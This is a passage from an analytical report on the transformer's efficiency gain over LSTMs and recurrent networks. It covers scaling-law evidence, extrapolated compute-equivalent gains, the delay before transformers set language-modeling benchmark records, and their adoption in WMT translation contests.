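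The results at 7 billion parameters are much weaker evidence about 2017. Danieli and colleagues started from a modern transformer and replaced only its attention layers. Their models also include convolutions and gated connections from Mamba, a 2023 design. Mishra and colleagues likewise placed their GRU in a deep stack with modern feed-forward layers and normalization. These networks are in some ways closer to a transformer without attention than to an LSTM of 2017. They show that self-attention is not necessary for low average loss, but a developer in 2017 could not have built them.

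### Hindsight and unequal effort

These comparisons may favor the older architectures, which benefit from years of later research, much of it on transformers, and from teams who want to show that recurrence still works. The transformers don't always get equal treatment. Melis compared recurrent networks from 2022 mostly with a transformer from 2019. Danieli and colleagues added Mamba's additional layers to their recurrent networks but not to their transformer. Beck and colleagues developed xLSTM and based the shared training procedure on one they had used for it.

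But comparisons in 2018 overstated the transformer's advantage for similar reasons. On WikiText-103 and enwik8, the recurrent networks of similar size had been trained much less, and on Penn Treebank, where LSTMs were carefully tuned, the transformer had hardly any lead. Melis argues that recurrent networks remained underrated because they were slow and unfashionable, so few people used the compute needed to find out how good they were.

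The second bias matters more for interpreting the benchmark record, because the record consists of those 2018 comparisons. Because of this bias, the jumps on WikiText-103 and enwik8 overstate how much replacing recurrence with self-attention helped by itself. The jumps may still fairly measure what the transformer made practical, since its speed was one reason its developers could train it so much longer.

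### Long context and training speed

The largest remaining difference is hard to see in average loss, because most words can be predicted from the words just before them. LAMBADA, the final-word test also used for GPT-2, uses passages where the last word depends on earlier context. Sun and Iyyer's feed-forward network predicted 0.4% of these words correctly, compared with 30.6% for the transformer. On ordinary passages from the same source, the scores were 30.5% and 35.8%.

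A recurrent network can carry forward only as much information as its memory holds, whereas a transformer keeps keys and values for every earlier word in its context. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent GRU had slightly lower perplexity than the transformer but averaged 25.2 on six tests of finding information in a text, against the transformer's 45.5. Nearly all of this gap comes from two tests that require copying specific facts from documents and web pages, on which the GRU scored 5.2 and 18.4 and the transformer 67.0 and 70.1. On the other four tests, the GRU averaged 31.9 and the transformer 34.0.

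Memory size appears to be the main cause. When Mishra and colleagues enlarged M²RNN's memory without adding parameters, its average on these tests rose from 19.8 to 27.1, while its perplexity improved only from 24.2 to 22.8. But the transformer scored lower than the GRU on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs (11.2 versus 19.4), perhaps because many inputs were longer than the 4,096-token sequences the models were trained on.

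Recurrent networks in their original form also still train more slowly than transformers. Even with software written specially for it in 2026, the 7-billion-parameter GRU processed about 12 billion tokens a day on eight GPUs with passages of 4,096 tokens. In a separate test, the transformer processed about 28 billion. Minimal LSTMs, ParaRNN and xLSTM avoid most of this slowdown, but only by changing how the recurrence works.

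## Whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute

Small experiments on text and speech suggest that the transformer's lead over a plain LSTM widens as training runs get larger, but its lead over redesigned recurrent networks hardly changes in larger experiments. If the lead does widen, an advantage that looked modest in 2018 could, a few years later, match the gain from using hundreds of times as much compute, without any further invention.

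### How different slopes produce a growing gain

Suppose that the reducible loss $\ell$ of an old and a new method falls as a power of training compute $C$:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}=A_{\text{old}}\,C^{-a},\qquad \ell_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{new}}\,C^{-b}$$

Plotted on logarithmic axes, each equation is a straight line, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how steeply the lines fall. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between them. For a new-method model trained with compute $C$, it works out as

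$$\text{gain}=\left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/a}C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gain grows with scale as long as the lines stay straight.

If the scaling exponent is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, and compute $C$ is measured in units of the amount at which both have a reducible loss of 3 nats, the gain is $C^{0.25}$. The old method needs that many times as much compute to match the new method's loss at $C$.

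| Compute | Old method's loss | New method's loss | Difference in nats | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 2.40 | 2.27 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 100 |

Someone who tested both methods at 16 units would find a twofold gain and might reasonably call the new method a small improvement. At 100 million units, the gain is 100-fold.

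Between the last two rows, the difference in nats shrinks slightly while the gain in compute grows tenfold, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. The transformer's lead on a benchmark measured in loss could therefore hold steady, or even narrow, while its lead in compute was growing fast.

### Early comparisons in text and speech

Most early scaling studies could not show whether architecture affects the slope because each used the same transformer implementation throughout, as *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) points out.

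For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained some LSTMs alongside their transformers. They trained both on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared them by number of parameters, excluding the word vectors. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind further into the passage.

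Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss on a token falls as a power of the token's position in the passage, and falls more steeply in larger models. If the transformer's lead comes from using earlier text, and larger transformers use it better, the lead should grow with model size.

However, they compared networks of equal size, not equal compute, and the two kinds of comparison can rank architectures differently. In the same paper, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly did slightly better than an ordinary transformer at equal parameter count, but slightly worse at equal compute. The LSTM comparison therefore can't be converted directly into a compute-equivalent gain.

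Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured how quickly LSTMs and transformers improved with compute, though for speech rather than text. At Amazon, they trained both on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next ten slices of sound. They chose each network's depth and width separately, because the LSTM worked best with a few wide layers and the transformer with more, narrower ones.

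| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for compute | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Increase in compute needed to halve reducible loss | 63.5-fold | 33.7-fold |

The LSTM was better at small sizes. The transformer's steeper slope implies that it eventually overtakes the LSTM, and that its gain then grows by about half with every tenfold increase in compute. Both networks approached the same irreducible loss, which suggests that this loss comes from the recordings rather than the architecture.

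### Evidence for nearly equal slopes

Gundlach and colleagues cite other work, by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022, as reporting that scaling exponents change little between architectures or optimizers. On this view, the exponent depends mostly on the data, and a better architecture shifts the scaling line without changing its slope.

Beck and colleagues ran the largest test, comparing transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in training runs of $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents relating loss to compute were 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTMs, which means that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10.9% for the transformer and 10.3% for the xLSTM. With 550 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.049 and 0.047.

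Taken at face value, the small difference means transformers would slowly catch up, but xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range. As Beck and colleagues lengthened the training passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, attention used more of the transformer's compute budget, the best transformer for a given budget became smaller, and xLSTM's lead grew.

These exponents are not comparable with those from the speech study because Beck and colleagues fitted them to the loss without subtracting its irreducible part. Their result still shows that a recurrent network can scale almost as steeply as a transformer. But xLSTM differs too much from the LSTMs of 2017 for its slope to be strong evidence of how those models scaled.

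### Small LSTMs and transformers on web text

Gundlach and colleagues tested the older kind of network directly. They trained four types of model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages:

- a modern transformer with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters
- a "retro" transformer, which reverses four later changes to bring the design close to that of 2017
- a single-layer LSTM with between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters, based on the careful tuning by Melis and colleagues in 2017
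- a two-layer LSTM, as a check on the choice of one layer

Each model read passages of 128 tokens and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The team set the learning rate by trying eight values at each of eleven widths in short runs, then fitting a curve for each architecture. They removed dropout from the LSTM because there was enough text to make overfitting unlikely. Removing it lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test at one size.

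After subtracting an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats per token, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

| Model | Exponent | Coefficient $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Single-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

To reach a total loss of 5.3 nats, an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4 nats, it needed 29 times as much. (The rounded values in the table give 6.8 and 25.) Even the harder target is a weak result, with a perplexity of 81 per word piece. According to these slopes, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

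Almost all of the difference in slope is between the LSTM and the two transformers. Together, the changes that distinguish the modern transformer from the retro one gave only a 1.33-fold gain and barely changed the slope. Switching optimizers also shifted the line without changing its slope much.

The gains from individual changes also did not multiply. Multiplying the gains from the four later changes, each tested alone, predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but the actual combined gain was 1.33-fold. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the same method predicted 21.7-fold, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that undoing one change in a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit the older version, like putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

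### From 29-fold to 3,360-fold

The largest figures come from extending the fitted lines to the compute of historical training runs. At 2017 levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was worth about 77-fold. For 2023 they use a training run of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations:

| Step | Gain at 2023 compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the advice of 2020 | 352 | 352 |
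| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 1,309 |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 3,360 |

The running totals are calculated from unrounded values. On a logarithmic scale, the first step accounts for 72% of the total and the first two for 88%.

The second step corrects for a mistake in how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model about five times larger and using only twice as much data for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, working on a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should instead grow equally, by roughly 3.2-fold each. The earlier advice was close to right at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following it wasted almost no compute at $10^{19}$ operations, but took 3.7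 times as much compute as necessary at $1.3\times10^{22}$. The waste thus grew with scale too, although it was unrelated to architecture. The calculation assumes that developers followed the advice, and for many models only the developer knows whether that is true.

The 2.6-fold gain in the last row includes an assumed factor of two, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models. The total leaves out gains from better data and tokenizers.

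### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments used far less compute than the training runs they are meant to describe. With 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM would have used roughly $10^{17}$ operations. By the fitted equations, an LSTM would need more than $10^{25}$ operations to match a retro transformer trained with $1.3\times10^{22}$. That comparison holds only if the LSTM's fitted line stays straight for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even the 29-fold gain seems to require some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 nats at about $8\times10^{17}$ operations.

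In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter discussing the first version of the paper, Anson Ho called this "heroically extrapolating" but accepted that the basic idea was plausible. Ho worried that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. If the lines bend towards each other above $10^{18}$ operations, most of the 352-fold gain disappears.

The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they let that loss change too, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The statistical error on the exponents is much smaller than 25%, but imperfect tuning could easily cause an error of that size.

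The LSTM is more likely than the transformer to have been imperfectly tuned. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with an earlier study that used the same tokenizer and similar data, but Gundlach and colleagues found almost no earlier scaling work on LSTMs to check against. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope, and that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well.

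Using a single layer is reasonable for small models but less so for large ones. The two-layer LSTM did worse at every size tested, and Droppo and Elibol's best proportions, 256 units of width per layer, also imply one or two layers at these widths. But a single-layer LSTM can grow only by becoming wider, and most of the parameters this adds go to word vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and a width of 384, word vectors take up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million to process context. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters for processing context. The LSTM's shallow slope may therefore partly reflect the limited value of wider word vectors.

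The extrapolation describes an LSTM that nobody would have built. A developer with 2023 levels of compute but no transformers would presumably have used a deeper network, probably with attention added, since Google's 2016 translation system already combined many LSTM layers with attention.

Two settings affect the comparison in opposite directions. The LSTM's error signal travelled back only 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn from earlier text. The passages were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little chance to benefit from long context, where Kaplan and colleagues found its lead.

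### Checks against other estimates

Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77-fold gain at 2017 compute as slightly larger than earlier estimates, and attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 7-fold in their preprint and just under 10-fold in the published version. The 60-fold figure is closer to Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold estimate for three years of progress in translation.

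The estimates differ even more at higher compute. For $10^{22}$ operations, Ho and colleagues estimate an 8.4-fold gain, about a fortieth of the 352-fold gain extrapolated for a slightly larger run. Their equation gives transformers and other models the same exponents, so fitting it could hardly have revealed a gain that grows quickly with scale. Their low estimate is therefore weak evidence against such growth, but it doesn't support a 60-fold gain in 2017 either.

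The other estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for 2017 comes from Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, who put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. They derived it from the training costs in "Attention Is All You Need". The lower figure compares the base transformer with a system that took $7.7\times10^{19}$ operations, and the upper figure compares the big transformer with one that took $1.2\times10^{21}$. Both rivals were ensembles of eight convolutional networks, so neither comparison measures a switch from LSTMs. (Sanderson and colleagues also give the first as a French result, when it belongs to the German ensemble.)

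A 77-fold gain over a plain single-layer LSTM could be accurate, but it would not measure the transformer's advantage over the best recurrent networks available at the time, such as the translation model RNMT+.

Sanderson and colleagues proposed the distinction that Gundlach and colleagues later tested. They called an advance compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only at large scale, and classed the transformer as one, partly because of Droppo and Elibol's speech results. Their own experiments did not include LSTMs. They added various changes to small versions of GPT-2 and measured how quickly each version reached the baseline's final loss:

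| Change to the model | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (attention heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position signals | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |

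The first two changes harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one, which fits the idea that their effects depend on compute. But the gains from the other changes shrank as the model grew, although Sanderson and colleagues class them as independent of compute. This may not be a lasting trend, since the comparison covers only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps. Still, it shows that gains can shrink as well as grow with scale, so a gain measured in small models can overstate or understate the gain in larger ones.

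The experiments with GRUs and xLSTMs at billions of parameters do not support a permanently widening gap between transformers and recurrent networks in general. These results and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right if the shallow slope is specific to a plain LSTM with one layer and a small memory. In that case, part of the transformer's apparently growing advantage comes from features that recurrent networks could also have adopted, such as depth, residual connections and large feed-forward layers.

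The transformer's lead over the LSTMs of 2017 probably grew with compute. Both the text and speech experiments support this, and the transformer's use of longer context is a plausible reason. The size of the gain at 2023 compute is almost unknown.

### Better data after 2019

The 3,360-fold total accounts for much of the roughly 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Ho and colleagues' results, leaving a 6.5-fold gap. Both totals are extrapolations with very wide uncertainty, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, the researcher Steven Byrnes adds that the list of innovations omits those that made long contexts practical. If those innovations contributed much, some other part of the calculation must be too high.

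Better training data is another possible explanation for the missing progress. An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effects of data and model design for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, the researchers took one openly published model recipe, starting with GPT-2's, and one public collection of training text. They trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, with up to $10^{19}$ operations each. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training texts differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

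Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Because every recipe was a transformer, the experiment does not measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. It supports only the claim that changes to the transformer after 2019 added little at small scale. However, some of those changes were meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that runs of this size could not show. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

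Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from a rougher comparison. Seven years after GPT-2, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, improved learning algorithms 5, and software suited to the hardware 2.5. Both models are transformers, so the switch away from LSTMs contributed nothing to this factor of 600.

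In the newsletter, Ho also argues that improved data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent inventions do. Gains from such inventions should level off when training compute does, but Ho points out that models improved in the preceding year without much growth in compute.

### How one invention can look like years of progress

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a single switch to transformers can look like continuous algorithmic progress. In an example from Byrnes, transformers are $N$ times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch in 2018 and invent nothing more, but keep building larger models. A statistical method that attributes improvement to model size, data and the passage of time would give an estimate of a further tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year.

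The measured rate then depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, following the historical growth of about 4.1-fold a year. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second makes it clear that no new method was invented over the course of the series.

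A steeper slope would be easy to miss in the benchmark records. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year and the fitted slopes held, an LSTM's reducible loss would fall by 9.0% a year and a transformer's by 12.3%. Starting from 2 nats, the LSTM's loss would fall by 0.18 nats in the first year and the transformer's by 0.25. The difference of 0.07 nats a year is smaller than the effect of many individual changes in tuning or testing, and it would take several years of records to distinguish it from chance. The records could therefore look smooth even while the transformer's advantage, measured in compute, grew much larger.

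The older language-modeling benchmarks were also poorly suited to showing such a gain. Their training texts are fixed, so extra compute eventually stops helping, as happened even on One Billion Word by late 2018. Developers who wanted to use more compute had to move to larger collections of web text, so their scores could no longer be compared directly with the earlier ones.

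## The delay between publication and benchmark records

The transformer set a translation record in the paper that introduced it, but it took another 14 to 19 months to set one on the language-modeling benchmarks. Records on those benchmarks stayed on the old trend through 2017 and the first half of 2018 because nobody had yet entered a competitive transformer.

| Date | Months since June 2017 | Event | Developers |
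|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0 | Record on WMT 2014 | Google |
| January 2018 | 7 | Transformer that writes Wikipedia articles from source documents | Google |
| June 2018 | 12 | GPT takes the lead on GLUE, then two months old | OpenAI |
| August 2018 | 14 | Records on enwik8 and text8 | Google |
| September 2018 | 15 | Records on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word | Facebook |
| January 2019 | 19 | Record on Penn Treebank, but only among models without fine-tuning | Carnegie Mellon and Google |

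In the January 2018 project, Peter Liu and colleagues dropped the half of the transformer that encodes the source text. They joined the source documents and the article into one sequence and trained the remaining half to predict each next token, which made it a language model. GPT used the same design five months later. Developers had therefore turned the translation system into a language model within seven months, but they tested it on summarisation, so it does not appear in the results for the standard language-modeling corpora.

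### Why language-modeling records took over a year

Adapting the translation software for language modeling was probably not the main obstacle. The translation model's decoder already had a mask that hid later words, and Al-Rfou and colleagues used the same mask to set their character-level records. They referred readers to a public library, Tensor2Tensor, for details of the architecture. Their co-author Llion Jones had helped invent the transformer, so the team also had the expertise.

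Deeper networks were harder to train, and Al-Rfou and colleagues needed extra prediction tasks to get good results with more than ten layers. Their 64-layer model set a record on enwik8 by beating the best LSTM with dynamic evaluation, which their 12-layer model had failed to do.

A month later, Baevski and Auli made a simpler change. Each part of a transformer layer computes a function $F$ of its input $x$, adds the result to $x$, and normalizes the numbers (LN). They moved the normalization to the start:

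$$\text{original: } x\leftarrow\text{LN}(x+F(x)),\qquad\text{changed: } x\leftarrow x+F(\text{LN}(x))$$

In the changed version, the error signal can pass down through the additions without a normalization step rescaling it at every layer. Baevski and Auli report that this made training more effective. Their WikiText-103 model had 16 layers, compared with six in each half of the original translation model.

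Large vocabularies caused a different problem. Translation systems used tens of thousands of word pieces, far fewer than the number of words in the WikiText-103 and One Billion Word vocabularies. With an ordinary softmax on WikiText-103, Baevski and Auli could fit only 1,024 tokens on each GPU at a time instead of 4,096, and training took 57 hours instead of 30.

However, the computation a large softmax needs can't explain the whole delay, because word pieces would have avoided it, and translation teams had used them for years. Baevski and Auli also trained a transformer with a vocabulary of about 33,000 word pieces. Converted to whole words, its perplexity was 23.45, which is 0.22 nats better than the previous record of 29.2. But this version benefited from the moved normalization and from 16-bit training, which Baevski and Auli took from Ott and colleagues' 2018 work on translation, so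 a team in mid-2017 might not have done as well.

Memory also limited translation models. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, describe how a team from Karlsruhe recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. The team could then fit a model four times as large on one GPU, and gained 1.2 BLEU points.

Fixed context was a more specific problem for language modeling, because a language model has to continue through a long article, while a translation system usually handles one sentence at a time. Al-Rfou and colleagues' model had to recompute its whole context for every character, so testing it took a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues also found that when text was split into segments, the original way of marking word positions worked well only if training ignored the first half of each segment, where words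 have little context. Transformer-XL's memory and relative positions removed both problems, but not until January 2019.

The computing power needed was large but not prohibitive. The best character-level model took 175 hours on a single Google Cloud TPU, and Baevski and Auli's WikiText-103 record took 67 hours on eight GPUs, a small fraction of the GPU time used to train Jozefowicz and colleagues' 2016 LSTM. Several of the obstacles had fairly simple solutions, so part of the delay may just reflect how few people tried to set these records with a transformer.

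### The old architectures kept improving

Other models improved the benchmark records before transformer results appeared. On WikiText-103, the record perplexity fell from 37.2 in June 2017 to 29.2 in March 2018. If Baevski and Auli's transformer perplexity of 18.7 had appeared in June 2017, it would have lowered the record by 0.69 nats instead of 0.45, so the delay reduced the visible jump by about a third.

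On Penn Treebank, LSTMs improved so much during the delay that Transformer-XL did not set a record. Among models without dynamic evaluation, the record perplexity was 62.4 when the transformer appeared, and Transformer-XL's 54.52 would have beaten it by 0.13 nats. By January 2019 the record was 52.38, and Transformer-XL missed it by 0.04 nats. The comparison with the earlier record is hypothetical, because Transformer-XL relied on regularisation methods like those of AWD-LSTM, which came out two months after the transformer. Still, it shows how much better LSTMs reduced the jump. On One Billion Word, the best single-model score stayed at 28.0 from January 2017 until the first transformer record, so the delay did not shrink the transformer's gain there.

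### How fast the transformer spread

The clearest evidence on adoption comes from the annual WMT translation contest, whose organisers publish a description of each system. Teams translated the 2017 test set in the spring, before the transformer paper appeared. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues, 2017) describes recurrent networks with attention for all 12 of the team's news translation directions. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that SYSTRAN, a translation company, used LSTMs with attention.

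A year later, most teams had switched. Bojar and colleagues counted these systems in the 2018 contest:

| Type of system | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 29 | 76% |
| Basic recurrent network with attention | 4 | 11% |
| Phrase-based | 3 | 8% |
| Rule-based | 2 | 5% |

When the organisers polled the teams in 2019, teams reported using a transformer in more than 80% of about 60 responses. This figure is not quite comparable with the 2018 count, which sorts systems by their main approach, because the poll includes systems that combine a transformer with another approach. But most of the switch to transformers clearly happened in the first year.

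Some groups took longer to switch to transformers. Edinburgh used only recurrent networks in 2017. In 2018 it combined two transformers with two deep recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish, and used only recurrent networks for its other languages. By 2019 its systems were transformers. Other teams also mixed architectures in 2018. Cambridge combined two transformer-like models with a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a phrase-based system, and the transformer-like models probably had the most influence on the output.

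Ready-made software helped the transformer spread. By 2018, teams in the contest were using transformers from at least four toolkits: Marian, OpenNMT, Sockeye and Tensor2Tensor. Documentation could be slower to change. *OpenNMT* (2018), a paper on one of these toolkits, still said it was important to use a gated recurrent network such as an LSTM, even though a team used the toolkit's transformer in that year's contest.

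### Studies of the research literature

Evidence from published papers covers more of the field but dates the change less precisely. Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, analysed 55,366 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing conferences and journals. Their software extracted the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in each paper. For a method $x$ and a task $y$, they measured how much the connection changed between two years:

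$$\delta_y(x)=\frac{|C_{t_1}(x,y)-C_{t_2}(x,y)|}{\sum_e\left(C_{t_1}(e,y)+C_{t_2}(e,y)\right)}$$

$C_t(x,y)$ is how often the method and the task occur in the same sentence in papers from year $t$, and the sum covers all methods mentioned with that task. They then estimated how strongly this change affected the task's share of all papers.

Pramanick and colleagues found that recurrent networks had the strongest effect on language modeling from 2003 to 2017, and transformers from 2018 to 2022. This fits the benchmark chronology but can't show when the switch happened, because they chose the boundary between the two periods themselves, based on their view of the field's history. Running their method on single years, which they say is possible, would give a better date. The ACL Anthology also lags behind preprints, and some influential work, such as RoBERTa, appeared only as a preprint.

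The ranking is also weak evidence of the size of the transformer's influence. In machine translation, the estimated effect for 2018 to 2022 was 0.2515 for transformers, 0.2507 for the METEOR metric and 0.2503 for the related task of language generation. These differences are too small to clearly identify a main cause. The measure also uses the absolute size of the change, so a declining method can score as highly as a spreading one. Of the 16 tasks studied, transformers ranked first in two and pretrained language models in three. In the other 11, the strongest influence was a dataset, a related task or neural networks in general.

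*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) instead counted a paradigm shift when researchers reformulated a task, for example by turning a labelling problem into text generation. It followed tasks from 2012 to 2021 and found that such shifts became more frequent after pretrained models appeared. But a team could adopt a transformer without reformulating its task, so these counts do not measure the spread of the architecture.

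Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The researchers described recurring cycles in the field but regarded recent changes in benchmark culture and software infrastructure as new. The role of shared toolkits in the WMT contest fits their account. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examines how the term "language model" came to refer to different systems over time. Searching papers for that term would therefore not reveal the change from LSTMs to transformers, since researchers used it for both.

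### Why slow adoption smooths averages but not records

A benchmark record improves as soon as one group succeeds with a new architecture, while the field's average improves only as more groups switch to it. Suppose ten groups work on the same benchmark and start with a loss of 4.00 nats. Ordinary progress lowers each group's loss by 0.05 nats every six months, and switching to the new architecture gives a one-time reduction of another 0.40 nats. One group has switched after six months, four after a year, seven after 18 months and all ten after two years.

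| Months | Groups that have switched | Record | Average of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.91 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| 18 | 7 | 3.45 | 3.57 |
| 24 | 10 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The record falls by 0.45 nats in the first six months and then returns to its old rate. The average falls three times as fast as before over the two years, but never by more than 0.17 nats in six months, and then also returns to its old rate. Someone who had only the averages might conclude that the field had two productive years with no single breakthrough. If the first group had switched a year later, the record would have dropped a year later but just as sharply.

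A temporary speed-up can be hard to detect in statistical studies that pool many models. Suppose a researcher compares the average rate of progress before the new architecture with the average over the following five years. In the example, the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.18 nats a year, because three of the five years are back at the old rate. A test on noisy data could easily miss that increase. Ho and colleagues' search for faster progress after 2017 has this weakness. Their separate estimate of the transformer's one-time gain avoids it because they labelled each model by architecture.

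Groups also differ in skill, so the gain from a new architecture can appear in the record as several smaller jumps. If the first group to switch had been 0.30 nats behind the leader, a 0.40-nat gain would have put that group only 0.10 nats ahead, and the other 0.30 nats would have appeared when the leader switched.

### When the record is smooth too

A large gain can also be hard to see in the records if the new method is only partly adapted when it first appears. Suppose the new architecture in the same example gives a gain of only 0.10 nats at first, and developers find another 0.10 nats every six months until the gain reaches 0.40. The record then falls by 0.15 nats in each of the four half-years. The total gain is the same, but no single entry stands out.

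WikiText-103 could easily have shown no visible break when the transformer arrived. Baevski and Auli's gain can be divided into three steps: the transformer itself, tied adaptive word vectors and longer context. If three teams had published these steps six months apart, starting in September 2018, the record would have fallen by 0.45 nats over the 18 months from March 2018. That is 0.30 nats a year, within the range of 0.27 to 0.41 estimated for the period before the transformer. The break is visible partly because one team published all three steps in a single paper.

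On enwik8 and text8, the gain came in two steps, but the first was large enough to show as a break in the trend among models with fixed weights.

A method can also fail to set a record because it is poorly adapted to the benchmark. Al-Rfou and colleagues tried their 64-layer transformer on One Billion Word in August 2018. It predicted one byte at a time and reached a word-level perplexity of 40.6, 0.37 nats worse than the best single LSTM. A month later, Baevski and Auli's word-level transformer beat that LSTM by 0.15 nats.
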